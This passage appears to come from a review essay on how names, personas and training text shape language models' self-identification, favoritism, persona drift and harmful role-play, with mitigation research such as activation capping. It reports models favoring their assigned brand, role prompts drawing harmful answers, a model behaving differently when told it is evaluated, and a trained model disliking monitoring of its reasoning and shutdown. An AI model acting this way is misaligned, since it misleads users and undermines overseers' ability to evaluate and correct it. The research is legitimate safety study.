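| GPT-4o: OpenAI over Google | 98% | 10% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash: Gemini over GPT | 99% | 56% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash: Gemini over Claude | 90% | 12% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash: Google over OpenAI | 85% | 44% |

The researchers invented an AI called Kingo and its maker, Ramp AI, so that the models they tested could have no earlier opinion of either. GPT-4o nevertheless assigned nearly every good word to Kingo when the prompt said that GPT-4o was Kingo. The same one-line prompts also shifted the preferences of Llama, Qwen, DeepSeek and Mistral models.

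GPT-4o's score of about 50% without a name came from averaging opposite preferences. In 239 of 240 conversations that compared GPT with Gemini, it favored one over the other, GPT 125 times and Gemini 114 times. The spread of the scores implies that most of these preferences were nearly total. The label therefore mostly determined which product GPT-4o favored, rather than whether it had a favorite. We would expect the unlabeled results if a model without a name sometimes plays a fan of one product and sometimes a fan of the other. But the researchers varied the order of the names, so GPT-4o may simply have given the good words to whichever name came first.

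The preference extended beyond the name to the company, as the table shows, and more weakly to the company's chief executive. When told it was ChatGPT, GPT-4o still preferred Google's Sundar Pichai to OpenAI's Sam Altman, favoring Altman on only 38% of the words. When told it was Gemini, it favored Altman on 9%. The label seems to have shifted an existing preference between the two men without replacing it, much as the simulator formula combines old and new evidence.

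The assigned name also affected simulated business decisions. In one experiment, the researchers posed as an executive hiring a marketing manager, and the candidate's profile praised one model and dismissed another. With the ChatGPT label, GPT-4o rated the candidate who praised GPT at 5.17 out of 7 and the one who praised Gemini at 4.98. With the Gemini label, it rated them 5.05 and 5.12. Other experiments involved security software and a medical chatbot that ran on one of the models. In 20 of 24 tests, the models gave significantly higher ratings to the option that matched their assigned name. The differences are small, mostly under a quarter of a point, but they could decide a close contest. If someone drew one rating of each option at random, the option that matched the label would have the higher rating about 66% of the time.

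### Is this role-play?

Lehr and colleagues argue that the models have a built-in association between "me" and "good", and that assigning a name only determines what this association applies to. They reject two other explanations. One is that merely mentioning a name makes a model favor it, even in a sentence like "You are not ChatGPT".

They ran six experiments with denials of this kind. In four, the model favored its real name less when the prompt denied that name than when it denied the rival's, as they had predicted, although one of these differences was not significant. The reverse happened in the other two, probably because of the wording. The prompts in the first four also described the model as a different, well-known one, while those in the other two contained only the denial. GPT-4o favored GPT 42% of the time after the longer denial of ChatGPT and 77% after the longer denial of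 Gemini. After the bare denials, the figures were 50% and 38%, respectively. A name can therefore have some effect just by appearing in the prompt, but the effect of identity was more reliable when the model had another identity to adopt.

The other explanation is that the models were playing a role to please the user. To test this, the researchers kept the name but also told the model to be "neutral and unbiased". GPT-4o's preference for GPT over Gemini fell only from 94% to 84%, and Gemini 2.0 Flash's preference for itself stayed at 99%. The instruction made no detectable difference in five of six repetitions of the business decisions. The researchers conclude that the models were not simply role-playing, because a role-playing model would have switched to the role of an unbiased assistant.

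That conclusion holds only for a narrow sense of role-play, in which the model treats the label as an order and carries it out. In the simulator account, role-play means predicting what a given speaker would say. A prompt with "You are ChatGPT" and an instruction to be neutral still identifies ChatGPT as the speaker, and most people who try to be unbiased about themselves remain biased. A model that predicts such a speaker should therefore produce favoritism too. So the experiment is evidence against the implicit-command explanation but provides little evidence against the simulator account.

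The word task is a weak test even against implicit commands, because the model has to write one of the two names after every word. The most natural way to stay neutral is to refuse. GPT-4o never refused in the original experiment, but with the two versions of the neutrality instruction it refused 91 and 65 times out of 480. The averages exclude these refusals, so they understate how much GPT-4o complied with the instruction. The business decisions are better evidence, since a neutral model could easily have given both candidates the same rating.

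Lehr and colleagues offer further evidence against role-play from a test that replaced the names with pronouns. With no system prompt, GPT-4o favored "I", "me" and "myself" over words like "they" on 99.9% of the items, and Gemini 2.0 Flash did so on 78%. The researchers argue that the models weren't playing a role because nobody had assigned them one. But a chat model plays the Assistant by default, so it has a role before anyone writes a prompt. The researchers also suggest that the preference may come from associations in pre-training. People usually write more warmly about themselves and their own side than about strangers, and a model trained to predict text should pick this up.

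These results show that the models generally tended to favor whoever "I" referred to, but not that they were attached to any particular self. One false sentence made GPT-4o favor a rival, and a person with a settled self-image would not switch loyalties so easily. But GPT-4o had little sense of an identity to defend when used through the API. Models that can identify themselves may be less likely to accept a false name. Four models that reason before answering correctly named their model family in 314 of 320 trials, even when the question implied a wrong one, which was one reason the researchers used older kinds of model for the false names.

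### Group labels, with and without a cost

*Why LLM Agents Favor Their Group* (Chen, 2026) measured how much a label matters when acting on it means giving something up. The study covered fifteen models from OpenAI and three from Anthropic. Each simulated society had eight agents in two groups with arbitrary names such as Blue and Gold. Each agent divided ten points between a member of its own group and a member of the other, sometimes with the group labels hidden. The label's effect is how much more an agent favored its own group when the labels were visible than when they were hidden.

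When the agents could keep nothing for themselves, as in earlier studies of this kind, twelve of the OpenAI models had a large label effect, with a median of about 6 points. When they could keep points, the median fell to about 2. Chen tested GPT-4.1 mini, a small model, and traced the change to particular phrases in the prompt. The model gave all ten points to one side in more than half of its answers when the prompt included the sentence "you receive nothing either way", in 25% without that sentence, and in none when it could also keep points.

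The drop is partly arithmetic, because most agents without any history kept between 3 and 9 points, and an agent that keeps 8 can't favor anybody by more than 2. The bias in how they divided the remaining points may therefore have fallen less than the medians suggest. But the total matters to a group that depends on its members' gifts, and that total fell a lot.

The points were also worthless to the agents, which couldn't spend them. The change was in the situation the prompt described. A character who divides someone else's money can show loyalty without losing anything, while one who divides its own has a reason to hold back, and a model can predict both without wanting anything. The result still matters for virtue labels, because being honest or generous usually means giving something up. A model told that it is honest may give honest-sounding answers to a questionnaire and still hide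 a mistake that would lower its score on a task. An experiment in which the model loses nothing by being honest will probably overestimate the label's effect. Human studies have this problem too, including the television experiments, where the purchases were imaginary.

Past behavior mattered more than the label. A history of ten rounds with one another added 3.5 to 8 points of favoritism among agents on eleven of the fifteen OpenAI models, even when the agents could keep points. To find out why, Chen replaced the real histories with invented ones. On every model, if the agent's own group had favored the other side, the agent did too. If everybody had shared equally, favoritism nearly vanished. In another version, each group had favored itself, but one member of the agent's own group had been stingy to the agent and one outsider had been generous. Agents on the eleven stronger OpenAI models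 favored the generous outsider, while those on the four smallest favored the stingy member of their own group.

Chen concludes that the agents had no fixed loyalty and mostly copied what they had seen their group do. Two of the invented histories tested the motive account's prediction that an agent's own past decisions influence it more than other agents' decisions do. One history contained only the agent's own decisions, and the other only those of the other agents. On ten of the fifteen OpenAI models, the other agents' decisions produced more favoritism, which supports Chen's conclusion. The comparison is uneven, because an agent's log probably held more decisions by others than by itself. Still, a strong wish to be consistent with one's own record should have produced the opposite pattern.

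Three of the newest models in the study, GPT-6 Astra, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Claude Opus 5.5, showed almost no label effect, with or without a cost. In games with real histories, GPT-6 Astra split its gifts evenly in 590 of 592 answers, but it favored its own group by 5.6 points after an invented history in which each group had favored itself. Claude Opus 5.5 copied a group that was generous to outsiders but hardly copied one that favored itself. Training may have given it a character that is reluctant to take its own side, so that neither a label nor an example does much to make it favor its group.

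Chen also tested a form of relabeling. Agents could change groups for free, but very few did. Chen then gave each agent an invented future in which it had changed groups anyway. On 14 of 15 models, agents favored their new group when dividing points between a stranger from that group and one from their old group. On three of those 14, GPT-5.6 Terra, GPT-5.2 and o4-mini, most agents still said they preferred their old group, so their stated preferences showed a resistance to the new label that their point allocations did not.

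### Identities that contradict themselves

Another way to test a model's attachment to a label is to give it a bad one and offer alternatives. A 2026 experiment used descriptions that identified a language model with, for example, its parameters, the current conversation or a lasting character. Each description also had a deliberately contradictory version. One such version said that the model felt solidarity with its other copies and also that they were strangers. A model received one description as its system prompt and rated from 1 to 5 how much it would like to switch to each of several options, which always included the description it already had.

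The experiment tested five models (GPT-4o, GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.1, Claude Opus 4.6 and Grok 4.3) in 4,200 trials. On average, they rated every coherent description higher than its contradictory version, though they never saw the two side by side. But models usually rated a contradictory description highly when it was assigned to them. Across 48 combinations of assigned contradictory descriptions and sets of alternatives, the assigned description received the highest average rating in 36 and the second highest in the other 12. Even the least popular contradictory description received a rating of 3.7 from models assigned to it.

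GPT-4o and Grok 4.3 account for much of this. Each rated its own contradictory description highest in every combination. GPT-4o rarely mentioned the contradictions at all, while Grok 4.3 often criticized them in the alternatives and missed them in its own. GPT-5.2 and the two Claude models were more critical and rated their own description highest less often, but they still rated a contradictory description higher when it was theirs.

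Claude Opus 4.6 usually noticed the contradictions but sometimes explained them away. In some answers, it called them productive because they reflected real uncertainty. In others, it decided that somebody had planted them as a test and judged only the rest of the text. The experimenter found no case where it made such excuses for a description that was not its own, and compared this pattern to cognitive dissonance.

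This looks like the most humanlike result of any experiment with identity prompts, but several simpler explanations fit it. Switching to the description a model already has changes nothing, and both Grok 4.3 and Claude Opus 4.1 sometimes gave this as their reason for a high rating. The instructions also asked for reasoning before the ratings, and a model that has to comment on a flawed text may make excuses for it because reviewers often do. A character built from a description should also tend to approve of that description, just as a monk character should approve of monasteries. Finally, the ratings had no consequences for the models. Given Chen's results, it would be worth repeating the experiment with a penalty, for example by letting a model keep its contradictory description only if it accepts a lower score on a later task.

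The results come without margins of error, so small differences between the models mean little. The favoritism was also narrow. Models given a contradictory description rated other contradictory descriptions only slightly higher than models given a coherent one did. If the label had changed their general attitude to contradictions, this difference should have been larger.

### When a user contradicts the system prompt

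In the experiments with names and contradictory descriptions, the label came from the system prompt, which has more authority than anything a user types. That may be part of why GPT-4o so easily identified as Gemini when given that false name. Users have a harder time renaming or relabeling a model.

Developers train this difference into a model. They write or generate conversations in which the user's request conflicts with the system prompt, and train the model to follow the system prompt. A bank's chatbot may learn to keep to questions about accounts when a customer asks for a poem, or to stay polite when someone asks it to play a harmful role. The training examples need not contain any labels, but a model that has learned to give less weight to users' commands may also give less weight to what users say about it.

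In the earlier example of the simulator formula, the odds of the honest character started at 1.5, "you are honest" multiplied them by 4, and "you are a liar" divided them by 10. Suppose training weakens both statements when they come from a user, so that "you are honest" multiplies the odds by only 1.5 and "you are a liar" divides them by only 2. The table gives the resulting probability that the honest character is speaking.

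| System prompt, then user | User's label has full weight | User's label has reduced weight |
|---|---|---|
| "You are honest", then "you are a liar" | 38% | 75% |
| "You are a liar", then "you are honest" | 38% | 18% |

With full weight, the order makes no difference. With reduced weight, the model seems to keep a good label when a user insults it, and it keeps a bad label just as firmly when a user compliments it. In both cases the model has not yet answered any questions, so it has no record to be consistent with, and the resistance comes entirely from the label's position in the context.

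A self-image could produce similar resistance, since people who think badly of themselves also resist compliments. But resistance that comes from a self-image should grow as people act on it, while training that favors the system prompt works from the first message. A researcher could test the two explanations by putting both labels in user messages. If the model then accepts the second label, its resistance depended on the authority of the system prompt. A researcher could also replace the system prompt partway through a conversation and keep the model's earlier replies. A model with a self-image should resist the replacement, while one that only follows authority should accept it at once.

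Replacing the system prompt isn't a decisive test, because a model that predicts characters would also treat its earlier replies as evidence for the old label. Overcorrection like that Swann and Hill saw in people would be more informative. A model that has learned to discount what users say about it should, at most, behave as if the user had said nothing. If a user calls a model a liar and it starts admitting, without being asked, mistakes it would otherwise have left out, the system prompt's priority over the user's messages can't explain the change.

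## How long an assigned character lasts in a conversation

Most experiments with identity prompts end after one answer, but a bank that labels its chatbot honest needs the label to still work on a customer's fiftieth message. Persona drift is a model's gradual movement away from an assigned or default character during a conversation. The delayed tests on schoolchildren checked for a similar change over several weeks, during which a child could forget the label. A model's input normally includes the whole label for every answer, so if the effect fades, there must be another reason.

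Luz de Araujo, Hedderich and colleagues (2025), in *Persistent Personas?*, measured drift in seven models over conversations of more than 100 rounds (a round is a user's message and a reply). They gave the models eight fictional characters to play, including the vampire Lestat and the spaceship computer HAL 9000. The system prompt described the character and told the model to stay in it, so the models received instructions as well as a label. The user interviewed the character about its life in half of the conversations and made ordinary requests, such as asking for a shortbread recipe, in the other half.

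Another model rated the replies from 1 to 5 for how well they fit the character's background, how much they sounded like the character, and how well they avoided slips such as mentioning being an AI. On a sample of 50 replies, its ratings were within one point of a human's 94% of the time. The researchers also stopped each conversation at ten places, from the very start to the full length, and asked the same test questions each time, so any difference between the answers had to come from the preceding conversation.

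All three ratings fell. When users interviewed the character, the drop became statistically significant only in the final rounds. When they made ordinary requests, it was significant by round 7, and the character never recovered. Few real conversations last 100 rounds, but conversations of seven rounds are not unusual.

In personality tests, the models drifted away from their characters and became more like the same models without a character. The researchers also searched for wording that distinguished models with a character from models without one, such as "Magnificent" for the boastful Gaston and "As an AI" for a model with no character. By the last round, they found 41% fewer of these patterns. Larger models drifted less, but even the largest drifted significantly.

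*The Governance of Human-LLM Interaction* (2026) reports a change in the same direction for simpler traits. Over 100 turns, sarcastic personas became less hostile and cold ones warmer, and both moved toward the model's usual style.

This is nearly the opposite of Nardo's conjecture that long conversations tend to end with the bad character. Several of the eight characters are villains or schemers, and at first the models answered dangerous questions more often in character than out of it. They refused more of these questions as the conversations went on. If a label loses influence, the model returns to the character that training made most likely, which for these models is a fairly careful Assistant.

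### Why the character fades

Luz de Araujo and colleagues suggest that the growing conversation dilutes the system prompt. A language model uses a process called attention to weight the text so far when producing each word. The weights add up to one, so new text can gain weight only if old text loses it. If every word had equal weight, a 200-word character description would have 20% of the weight in a 1,000-word context and 0.4% in a 50,000-word context. Real models weight some words far more than others, so the decline may be less steep.

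*Prompting Against Persona Drift* (Leins, Haase and colleagues, 2026) describes earlier work by Kenneth Li and others, who found drift within eight rounds and proposed a similar explanation. Li's group also designed a form of attention that guarantees the system prompt a minimum share.

Length can't be the whole cause, because characters faded faster under ordinary requests than in interviews even when the conversations contained the same amount of text. In the simulator account, a neatly organized recipe is evidence that the Assistant is speaking. But a perfect predictor's own replies don't change the odds of that on average, so the drift would have to come from the users' messages. People usually ask an assistant for recipes rather than a character such as a vampire, which fits the faster drift under ordinary requests.

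The argument about averages doesn't explain why the characters also faded in interviews about their own lives. They may have faded because the models predict imperfectly, or because distance also weakens the label's effect. The argument also assumes that a model picks its words at random in proportion to their probabilities, but the researchers always took the most likely word.

These results are harder to reconcile with the motive account, under which a model that has played Lestat for 100 rounds should have become committed to the part. A defender of the account could reply that the model's real self-image is the Assistant and that it was only playing the vampire.

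Danilov, Nourbakhsh and colleagues (2026), in *Many Are My Names*, found some support for the costume idea, mainly in Gemma 3 4B, a small model from Google. They used sparse autoencoders to compare the network's internal features when the model answered as itself, when it played a character such as an English teacher or a dog, and when it wrote a story. Features that make the model behave like the Assistant stayed partly active during role-play, but in stories they disappeared from the middle and later layers of the network. The evidence rests on only two to eight features per layer, but it suggests that a model told "You are Jane, an English teacher" is more like an actor than like a person in a novel. If so, drift may simply mean that the model stops playing the character and answers as itself again.

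### Deleting the label and keeping the conversation

A software fault produced a version of the deletion test that distinguishes between the accounts. *The Persona Is Still There, but Who Is Speaking?* (Fraile Navarro, 2026) describes a personal agent called Paul that ran on Claude Opus 4.5. In February 2026, the agent began to refer to Paul as someone else and sent its user a message saying that it couldn't message the user. The software had sent Paul's description only with the first message of each session. Every later message included the full conversation but not the description.

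Fraile Navarro then reproduced the fault on purpose. Each test session included one to fifteen automated checks, in which the software prompted the agent to see whether anything needed doing, followed by a message from a human. When the description accompanied every message, none of 20 sessions failed. Without it, 37 of 40 failed in some way, and in 31 of those the model treated Paul as somebody else. After one attempt to correct it, the model replied, "Still a conversation between [the user] and Paul — not for me." Restoring the description fixed all ten sessions in which he tried it.

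The model could sometimes stay in character without the label, based on the conversation alone. None of 20 sessions showed the confusion when a human exchange full of references to Paul's character replaced the automated checks. This result fits the simulator account's prediction about deleted labels better than the idea that the label was only a command.

A suitable reply is weak evidence that the character has survived. In ten other sessions without the description, where the human message didn't name Paul, the model answered normally but identified itself as Claude every time it was asked who it was. Of the 18 sessions that seemed to have recovered after a correction, the model answered as Paul in only one, compared with all 17 sessions that had kept the description.

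The deletion also left in place the software's own general system prompt, which was more than 27,000 characters long and gave the model a different, competing role with high authority. Still, if the model had been strongly attached to being Paul, it should have shown some reluctance to stop. Fifteen automated checks also did no more damage than one.

### Drift in long coding sessions

If the Assistant is the model's real self-image, it should last longer than an assigned character. Ding, Yu and colleagues (2026) tested this in *CONTEXTECHO* with 57 real programming sessions donated by volunteers, in which a model read files, ran commands and fixed errors for hours. At chosen points, the researchers copied the context, asked the model an unrelated question in the copy, and then discarded the copy so that the question couldn't affect the session.

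One question was "What's your favorite programming language and why?" After meaningless filler text as long as the session, Claude Sonnet 4.5 said it had no personal preferences. At one point in the real session, it chose Python because "the feedback loop is instant". A judge model scored such answers from 0 (drifted) to 3 (fully Assistant-like).

The main comparison tested 23 models, mostly at twelve places in one session of 9,643 steps. Seventeen scored at least 0.3 points lower after the real session than after filler. Claude Haiku 4.5 dropped by 0.83. Claude Opus 4.1 didn't drop, but it scored only 0.88 after filler, so it had little room to. Llama 3.3 70B didn't drop either, though it scored 2.62 after filler and had plenty of room.

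Drift usually began early and then stayed about the same, which slow dilution does not easily explain. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had drifted after the first step and Claude Sonnet 4.6 by step 25. Summarizing old messages to save space, which happened 169 times across the 57 sessions, made almost no difference to the drift.

The content of a particular session mattered little too. Sessions with their parts shuffled, and sessions from unrelated projects, had about the same effect as the real one. In the comparison of 23 models, the transcript came from Claude, so most of the models were continuing work they hadn't done. A predictor might well behave this way, because an assistant who has spent hours talking informally about code probably has a favorite language, whoever wrote the transcript.

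However, answers to "Who are you?" hardly changed. These models kept their identity but became somewhat less reserved than usual. The model that had been Paul could still hold a normal conversation after losing its identity. An experiment that checks only the name a model gives, or only how it talks, could therefore miss one of a label's effects.

The measured drift depends heavily on the judge. For Claude Sonnet 5, the main judge found an average drop of 0.17 points over the 57 sessions, but five judge models disagreed about whether scores rose or fell, and their combined estimate was 0.04. The judges agreed more about the larger differences between models. When Ding and colleagues added newer models in September 2026, Claude Opus 5 dropped by 1.20 points, Claude Fable 5.1 by 0.16 and GPT-6 by 0.01, so newer models are not always more stable.

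### What restating a label restores

An obvious remedy is to repeat the label. Ding and colleagues inserted a short exchange before the test question. It began "You are an AI assistant. You don't have aesthetic preferences" and ended with an example reply consisting of a single command. In ten sessions with Claude Sonnet 5, this raised the average score from 1.54 to 2.91. A similarly structured exchange about unit conversion raised it to 2.00, so about a third of the gain may come from any orderly interruption. The improvement was still there about 100 messages later, while the effect of restating the session's original goal faded.

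Each part of the reminder restored only the behavior it covered. With only the sentence about being an AI assistant, the model's answers about preferences were corrected, but it followed a formatting rule only about 30% of the time. With only the example, it followed the rule about 95% of the time but still talked about its favorite language.

The word "restored" is also too generous. Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 1.47 after filler text and 3.00 after the reminder, which made it more reserved than it had been without any drift. Telling a model that it has no preferences nearly tells it how to answer a question about them, so it seems more to have followed an implied instruction than returned to its earlier character. The reminder also worked slightly better in a user's message than in the system prompt, so its recency seems to have mattered more than its authority.

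Leins and colleagues gave the models a harder character to maintain, a student with ADHD who tells a friend about the school day. They ran 1,200 conversations on four models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5. After every four messages, four judge models rated the student's symptoms on a scale that goes up to 54. Some conversations included reminders, either on a fixed schedule or whenever the symptoms moved too far from their starting level. The last column of the table covers the period when reminders could have an effect.

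| Reminder | Score at start | Score at end | Reduction in rate of decline |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 27.5 | 7.6 | |
| "Remember your persona", fixed schedule | 26.9 | 10.9 | 22% |
| "Remember your persona", after drift | 26.6 | 10.6 | 27% |
| Full description, fixed schedule | 26.3 | 13.2 | 35% |
| Full description, after drift | 26.2 | 12.9 | 38% |
| Specific corrections, after drift | 26.6 | 18.9 | 87% |

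Reminding the model of its character only after it drifted was not reliably better than reminding it on a fixed schedule. Repeating the whole description worked somewhat better than telling the model to remember it, but nothing stopped the decline completely.

The software showed each reminder to the model for one reply and then removed it, but kept the reply. On the fixed schedule, symptoms held roughly steady in stretches that contained a reminder and fell by about five points in stretches that didn't. The reply written under a reminder apparently did little to sustain the character afterward. The comparison exaggerates the difference, because the stretches without reminders include the steep decline at the start of every conversation. Even so, the pattern resembles a model following a recent instruction more than a person whose self-image has been refreshed.

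Another model received a list of the symptoms that had weakened and wrote a few sentences telling the model playing the student how to correct them. Here, unlike in the 1975 classroom, detailed commands worked much better than a repeated label. But the comparison was uneven because only the commands drew on feedback about what was missing, and Leins and colleagues say the parts of this method need separate tests. The study also didn't test people. A real student might show fewer symptoms too as a chat about school moves on, so some of the decline may not be drift.

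### The Assistant Axis

In *The Assistant Axis*, Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026) looked for characters inside the networks of three open models (Gemma 2 27B, Qwen 3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B) instead of in their answers. Each layer of a model turns every word or part of a word into a list of thousands of numbers, called activations. We can think of each list as a point in space, with similar states of the network close together.

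The researchers used 275 roles, such as consultant, reviewer, ghost and bard, with five system prompts for each. The model answered the same 240 questions under every prompt, giving 1,200 answers per role. A judge model removed the answers that didn't express the role. The researchers then averaged the activations over all the words in the remaining answers, at a layer in the middle of the network. Because every role had the same questions, averaging mostly cancels the effect of any particular question and leaves a point that represents the role. The researchers also calculated a point for the model answering as itself.

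Next they used principal component analysis, which finds the direction along which a set of points varies most. In all three models, this direction ran from fantastical characters such as ghosts and bards to sober professionals such as reviewers and consultants. The Assistant was only 3% of the full range from the professional end. Along the next nine directions, it was at least 27% from either end. So the main difference between characters in these models is roughly how much they resemble the Assistant.

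For later experiments, Lu and colleagues defined the Assistant Axis more simply, as the line from the average activations for fully played roles to the average for the Assistant. They could push a model along this line by adding numbers to its activations, a technique called steering. When Qwen was told that it was an economist, it normally still said that Alibaba had developed it, but when steered away from the Assistant, it said it was born in São Paulo. Nobody had mentioned Brazil, so the character had acquired an unrelated trait, as the simulator account predicts, though it took steering and not just the label to bring this out.

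The axis also appears before post-training. When the researchers ran the base version of Gemma 2 on the same answers, they found nearly the same main directions. They then steered two base models toward the Assistant and had them complete the phrase "My job is to". The models more often described supportive work, such as a therapist's or a consultant's, and less often a religious purpose. Post-training seems to have built the Assistant partly from helpful people the model had already learned about from its training text, as Marks and colleagues would expect. But the researchers derived the axis from answers written by finished chat models, so the result shows that base models can distinguish such characters but doesn't show that they would adopt one unprompted.

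### Does a model stay where it was?

Lu and colleagues next followed the models through conversations of up to 15 turns with simulated users. The models stayed near the Assistant end while they helped with code or writing, but moved away when users talked about emotional problems or questioned them about their own nature. Danilov and colleagues saw something similar in their small models, which sometimes became theatrical when a user expressed strong emotion, Gemma at once and Llama over several turns. So the default Assistant can also drift when no one has assigned another character, which weakens the idea that it is a firmly held self-image.

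To find out what causes the movement, Lu and colleagues used the meaning of each user message to predict where the model's next reply would fall on the axis. The predictions accounted for 53% to 77% of the variation in the reply's position (R² of 0.53 to 0.77), but only 10% of the variation in how far it moved from the previous reply (R² of 0.10). They conclude that a model's position depends mostly on the latest message and much less on where the model was before. If that is right, the models have little tendency to stay consistent with their earlier replies.

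The figures don't establish this, because neither measures the influence of the previous position. Suppose that a reply's position depends only on the latest message, which accounts for a share V of the variation, and on chance, which accounts for the remaining share N. Let r be the correlation between the effects of successive messages. If the relationships are linear, the latest message should predict the change in position with

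R² = (1 − r)²V / (2(1 − r)V + 2N)

With V = 0.65, the result is about 0.33 when successive messages are unrelated (r = 0) and 0.10 when r = 0.55. A model with no tendency to stay where it was could therefore produce both reported figures.

The latest user message could predict a model's position even if the model had a strong tendency to keep its previous position. User messages depend on the conversation, since someone who has discussed grief for ten turns will probably write another message about grief. The latest message therefore predicts the model's position partly because it reflects the earlier conversation. It would be better to analyze the previous position and the latest message together, and to run an experiment that sends the same message after different conversations.

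In the studies of fictional characters and coding sessions, models answered identical questions differently after different conversations, so earlier text clearly matters. The effect may not come from a tendency to stay consistent with past turns, since a stranger's coding session had as much effect as the original. But all of this text appeared as the model's own earlier turns, so such a tendency could still explain the effect. The comparison between the Assistant and Bob would be more informative here than another long conversation.

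When two models talk to each other, each message responds to the last and influences the next, and the conversation can settle into a stable state. In *Attractor States Emerge in Multi-Turn LLM Conversations*, Ko and Geiping (2026) had copies of the same model debate 20 controversial topics for 20 turns. The debates began alike, but when compared by meaning and style, the final replies fell into separate groups, one for each model. This also happened when the speakers had neutral roles instead of opposing ones, and repeated runs ended similarly. Each model seems to return to its own manner when nobody else steers the conversation.

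A model doesn't always keep the helpful Assistant's manner throughout a conversation. Ko and Geiping cite Anthropic's report that conversations between copies of Claude Opus 4 entered a "spiritual bliss" state more than 90% of the time. The conversations moved from philosophy to mutual gratitude and then to symbols. One suggested cause is that each copy responded with slightly more enthusiasm than the other had shown.

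When two different models debated, each became more like the other, but not equally. Claude Haiku 4.5 changed little, and its partners shifted toward its habits, such as commenting on the discussion itself. GPT-4.1 nano changed easily. A label given to one of two cooperating AI agents therefore competes with the other agent's style as well as the model's own defaults.

### Harmful roles and activation capping

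A model playing a villain becomes safer as it drifts toward the Assistant, but it can give a harmful answer in its first reply. Lu and colleagues tested their three models with an existing collection of role prompts meant to produce harmful answers. The models gave harmful answers 65% to 89% of the time with these prompts, compared with 0.5% to 4.5% for the same kinds of questions without a role.

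The simulator formula allows for effects this large when a well-behaved model receives a bad label. But the prompts also told the models to take on the roles, so the rates don't measure the effect of a label alone.

Distance from the Assistant partly explains how often a model gives harmful answers. In another experiment, a model played one of the 275 roles for a turn and then received a harmful question. The farther its first reply was from the Assistant, the more often it gave a harmful answer, with correlations between 0.39 and 0.52. But the model gave harmful answers more often as a demon than as an angel, although the two roles are about equally far from the Assistant. Moving away from the Assistant allows the model to adopt other characters, and which character it adopts matters at least as much as the distance.

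The researchers then tried to hold the models in place with a method called activation capping. Let h be the activations at some layer, v the direction of the axis (scaled to length 1) and τ the lowest position that the researchers allow. The position of h on the axis is ⟨h, v⟩, and the method replaces h with

h − v · min(⟨h, v⟩ − τ, 0)

If τ is 5 and the position is 7, the minimum is 0 and nothing changes. If the position is 3, the minimum is −2, so the method adds 2v, which raises the position to 5. The rest of the activations stay the same. The researchers set τ near the Assistant's average position and applied the method to 8 of Qwen's 64 layers and 16 of Llama's 80.

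This reduced harmful answers by nearly 60% without lowering overall scores on tests of instruction following, general knowledge, mathematics and emotional intelligence. The improvement is large, but a 60% reduction would cut a rate of 65% to 26% and a rate of 89% to about 36%, both still many times the rate without a role.

These rates are for open models from 2024 and 2025, so they are a poor guide to the strongest models of late 2026. Ding and colleagues' September measurements are more recent, but they cover how a model talks about itself, not whether it helps with something dangerous.

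Ding and colleagues also steered Qwen 3 32B back toward the Assistant after a coding session. Its position on the axis recovered, but its answers about itself became slightly less Assistant-like, by 0.24 points. They steered at a single layer, whereas Lu and colleagues had to cap several layers at once to get a useful effect, so the two results may be compatible. Capping several layers after a long coding session would show whether the axis controls a model's everyday manner as well as its willingness to do harm.

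## Labels taught during training

A label in the training text becomes part of the model's parameters, so it doesn't need repeating as a conversation grows, unlike a label in a prompt, which may. Further training may weaken it.

### Learning from a description

In *Taken out of context*, Berglund, Stickland and colleagues (2023) ran the experiment with the German-speaking Pangolin. They trained base models on descriptions of seven invented chatbots, including Albatross, which answers incorrectly, but gave no examples. They then gave each model a chatbot's name and a question and checked whether it answered as that chatbot would.

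GPT-3 learned almost nothing from training on one sentence about each chatbot, repeated 300 times. It gave the right kind of answer at most 6% of the time, compared with 2% before training, and the researchers think the difference was noise. Training on 300 different paraphrases of each sentence, such as "Want German? Talk to Pangolin", raised this to 17%. GPT-3 probably failed some tests because it lacked the knowledge they required, such as the country telephone codes that one chatbot answers with. But the models were also better at recalling a description than at acting on it, and even the smallest learned to recall the descriptions. GPT-3 is many generations old, so these rates are a poor guide to current models.

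GPT-3 learned about seven chatbots with incompatible habits and imitated whichever one the prompt named, so a wish to live up to a description can hardly explain the result.

The source of a description also mattered. In another experiment, two invented news outlets described the same chatbots differently, and one was right more often. When the better outlet was right 75% of the time, the model favored its description for 92% of the chatbots about which the model had no other evidence. The test only required the model to recall a description, not to act on it, but the result is what we would expect if the model treats labels as evidence and gives more weight to reliable sources.

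Marks and colleagues describe a 2025 experiment by Hua and others, who trained a model called Llama Nemotron on documents about its own coding habits. According to the documents, it added type hints (notes on what kind of data a piece of code expects) only when it was being evaluated. After this training, the model added type hints when the prompt stated or implied that it was being evaluated.

These experiments taught specific habits (answering in German and adding type hints) rather than traits. *When AI Says It Feels* (2026) describes an experiment closer to a label, in which Chua and others trained models on text containing claims of consciousness. The models then expressed sadness about being shut down, a dislike of having their reasoning monitored and a wish for lasting memory, none of which the text had mentioned. They remained cooperative on practical tasks, so the training may have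 changed how they described themselves more than how they acted. Most people would expect a conscious machine to want these things, so this is a weak test of whether a label brings unrelated traits with it.

### Stories about good and bad AI systems

Much of the pre-training text about AI is unflattering. *Alignment Pretraining* (Tice, Radmard and colleagues, 2026) tested whether this affects a model's behavior by training four 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch. One was trained on ordinary web text and another on the same text with most discussion of AI removed. The other two were trained on ordinary text with invented articles, papers and stories added, making up about 1% of the data, in which AI systems faced important decisions. The AI systems behaved badly in the text added for one model and well in the text added for the other.

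The researchers then told each model that it was an AI assistant and gave it scenarios with two possible actions, one of which was misaligned. A misaligned action goes against what the people responsible for the AI want, for example by avoiding shutdown. The table shows how often the models chose the misaligned action before post-training. The invented documents covered situations like those in the first set of questions but not like those in the second.

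| Training text | Situations the documents covered | Other situations |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 45% | 40% |
| Most discussion of AI removed | 31% | 22% |
| Extra documents about badly behaved AI | 51% | 40% |
| Extra documents about well-behaved AI | 9% | 6% |

The good examples had a large effect, which spread to situations the documents hadn't covered. The bad examples had very little effect. A model that guessed would choose the misaligned action half the time, so 51% may not indicate a preference for it. Perhaps ordinary text already contains so many descriptions of dangerous AI systems that a few more make no difference, which would also explain why removing them helped.

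The second column is better evidence of generalization, because the models had read thousands of documents about each situation in the first column. But Claude Opus 4.5 wrote all the questions from similar texts about AI safety, and the good answers may share a recognizable style. Choosing between two actions is also more like filling in a questionnaire than acting.

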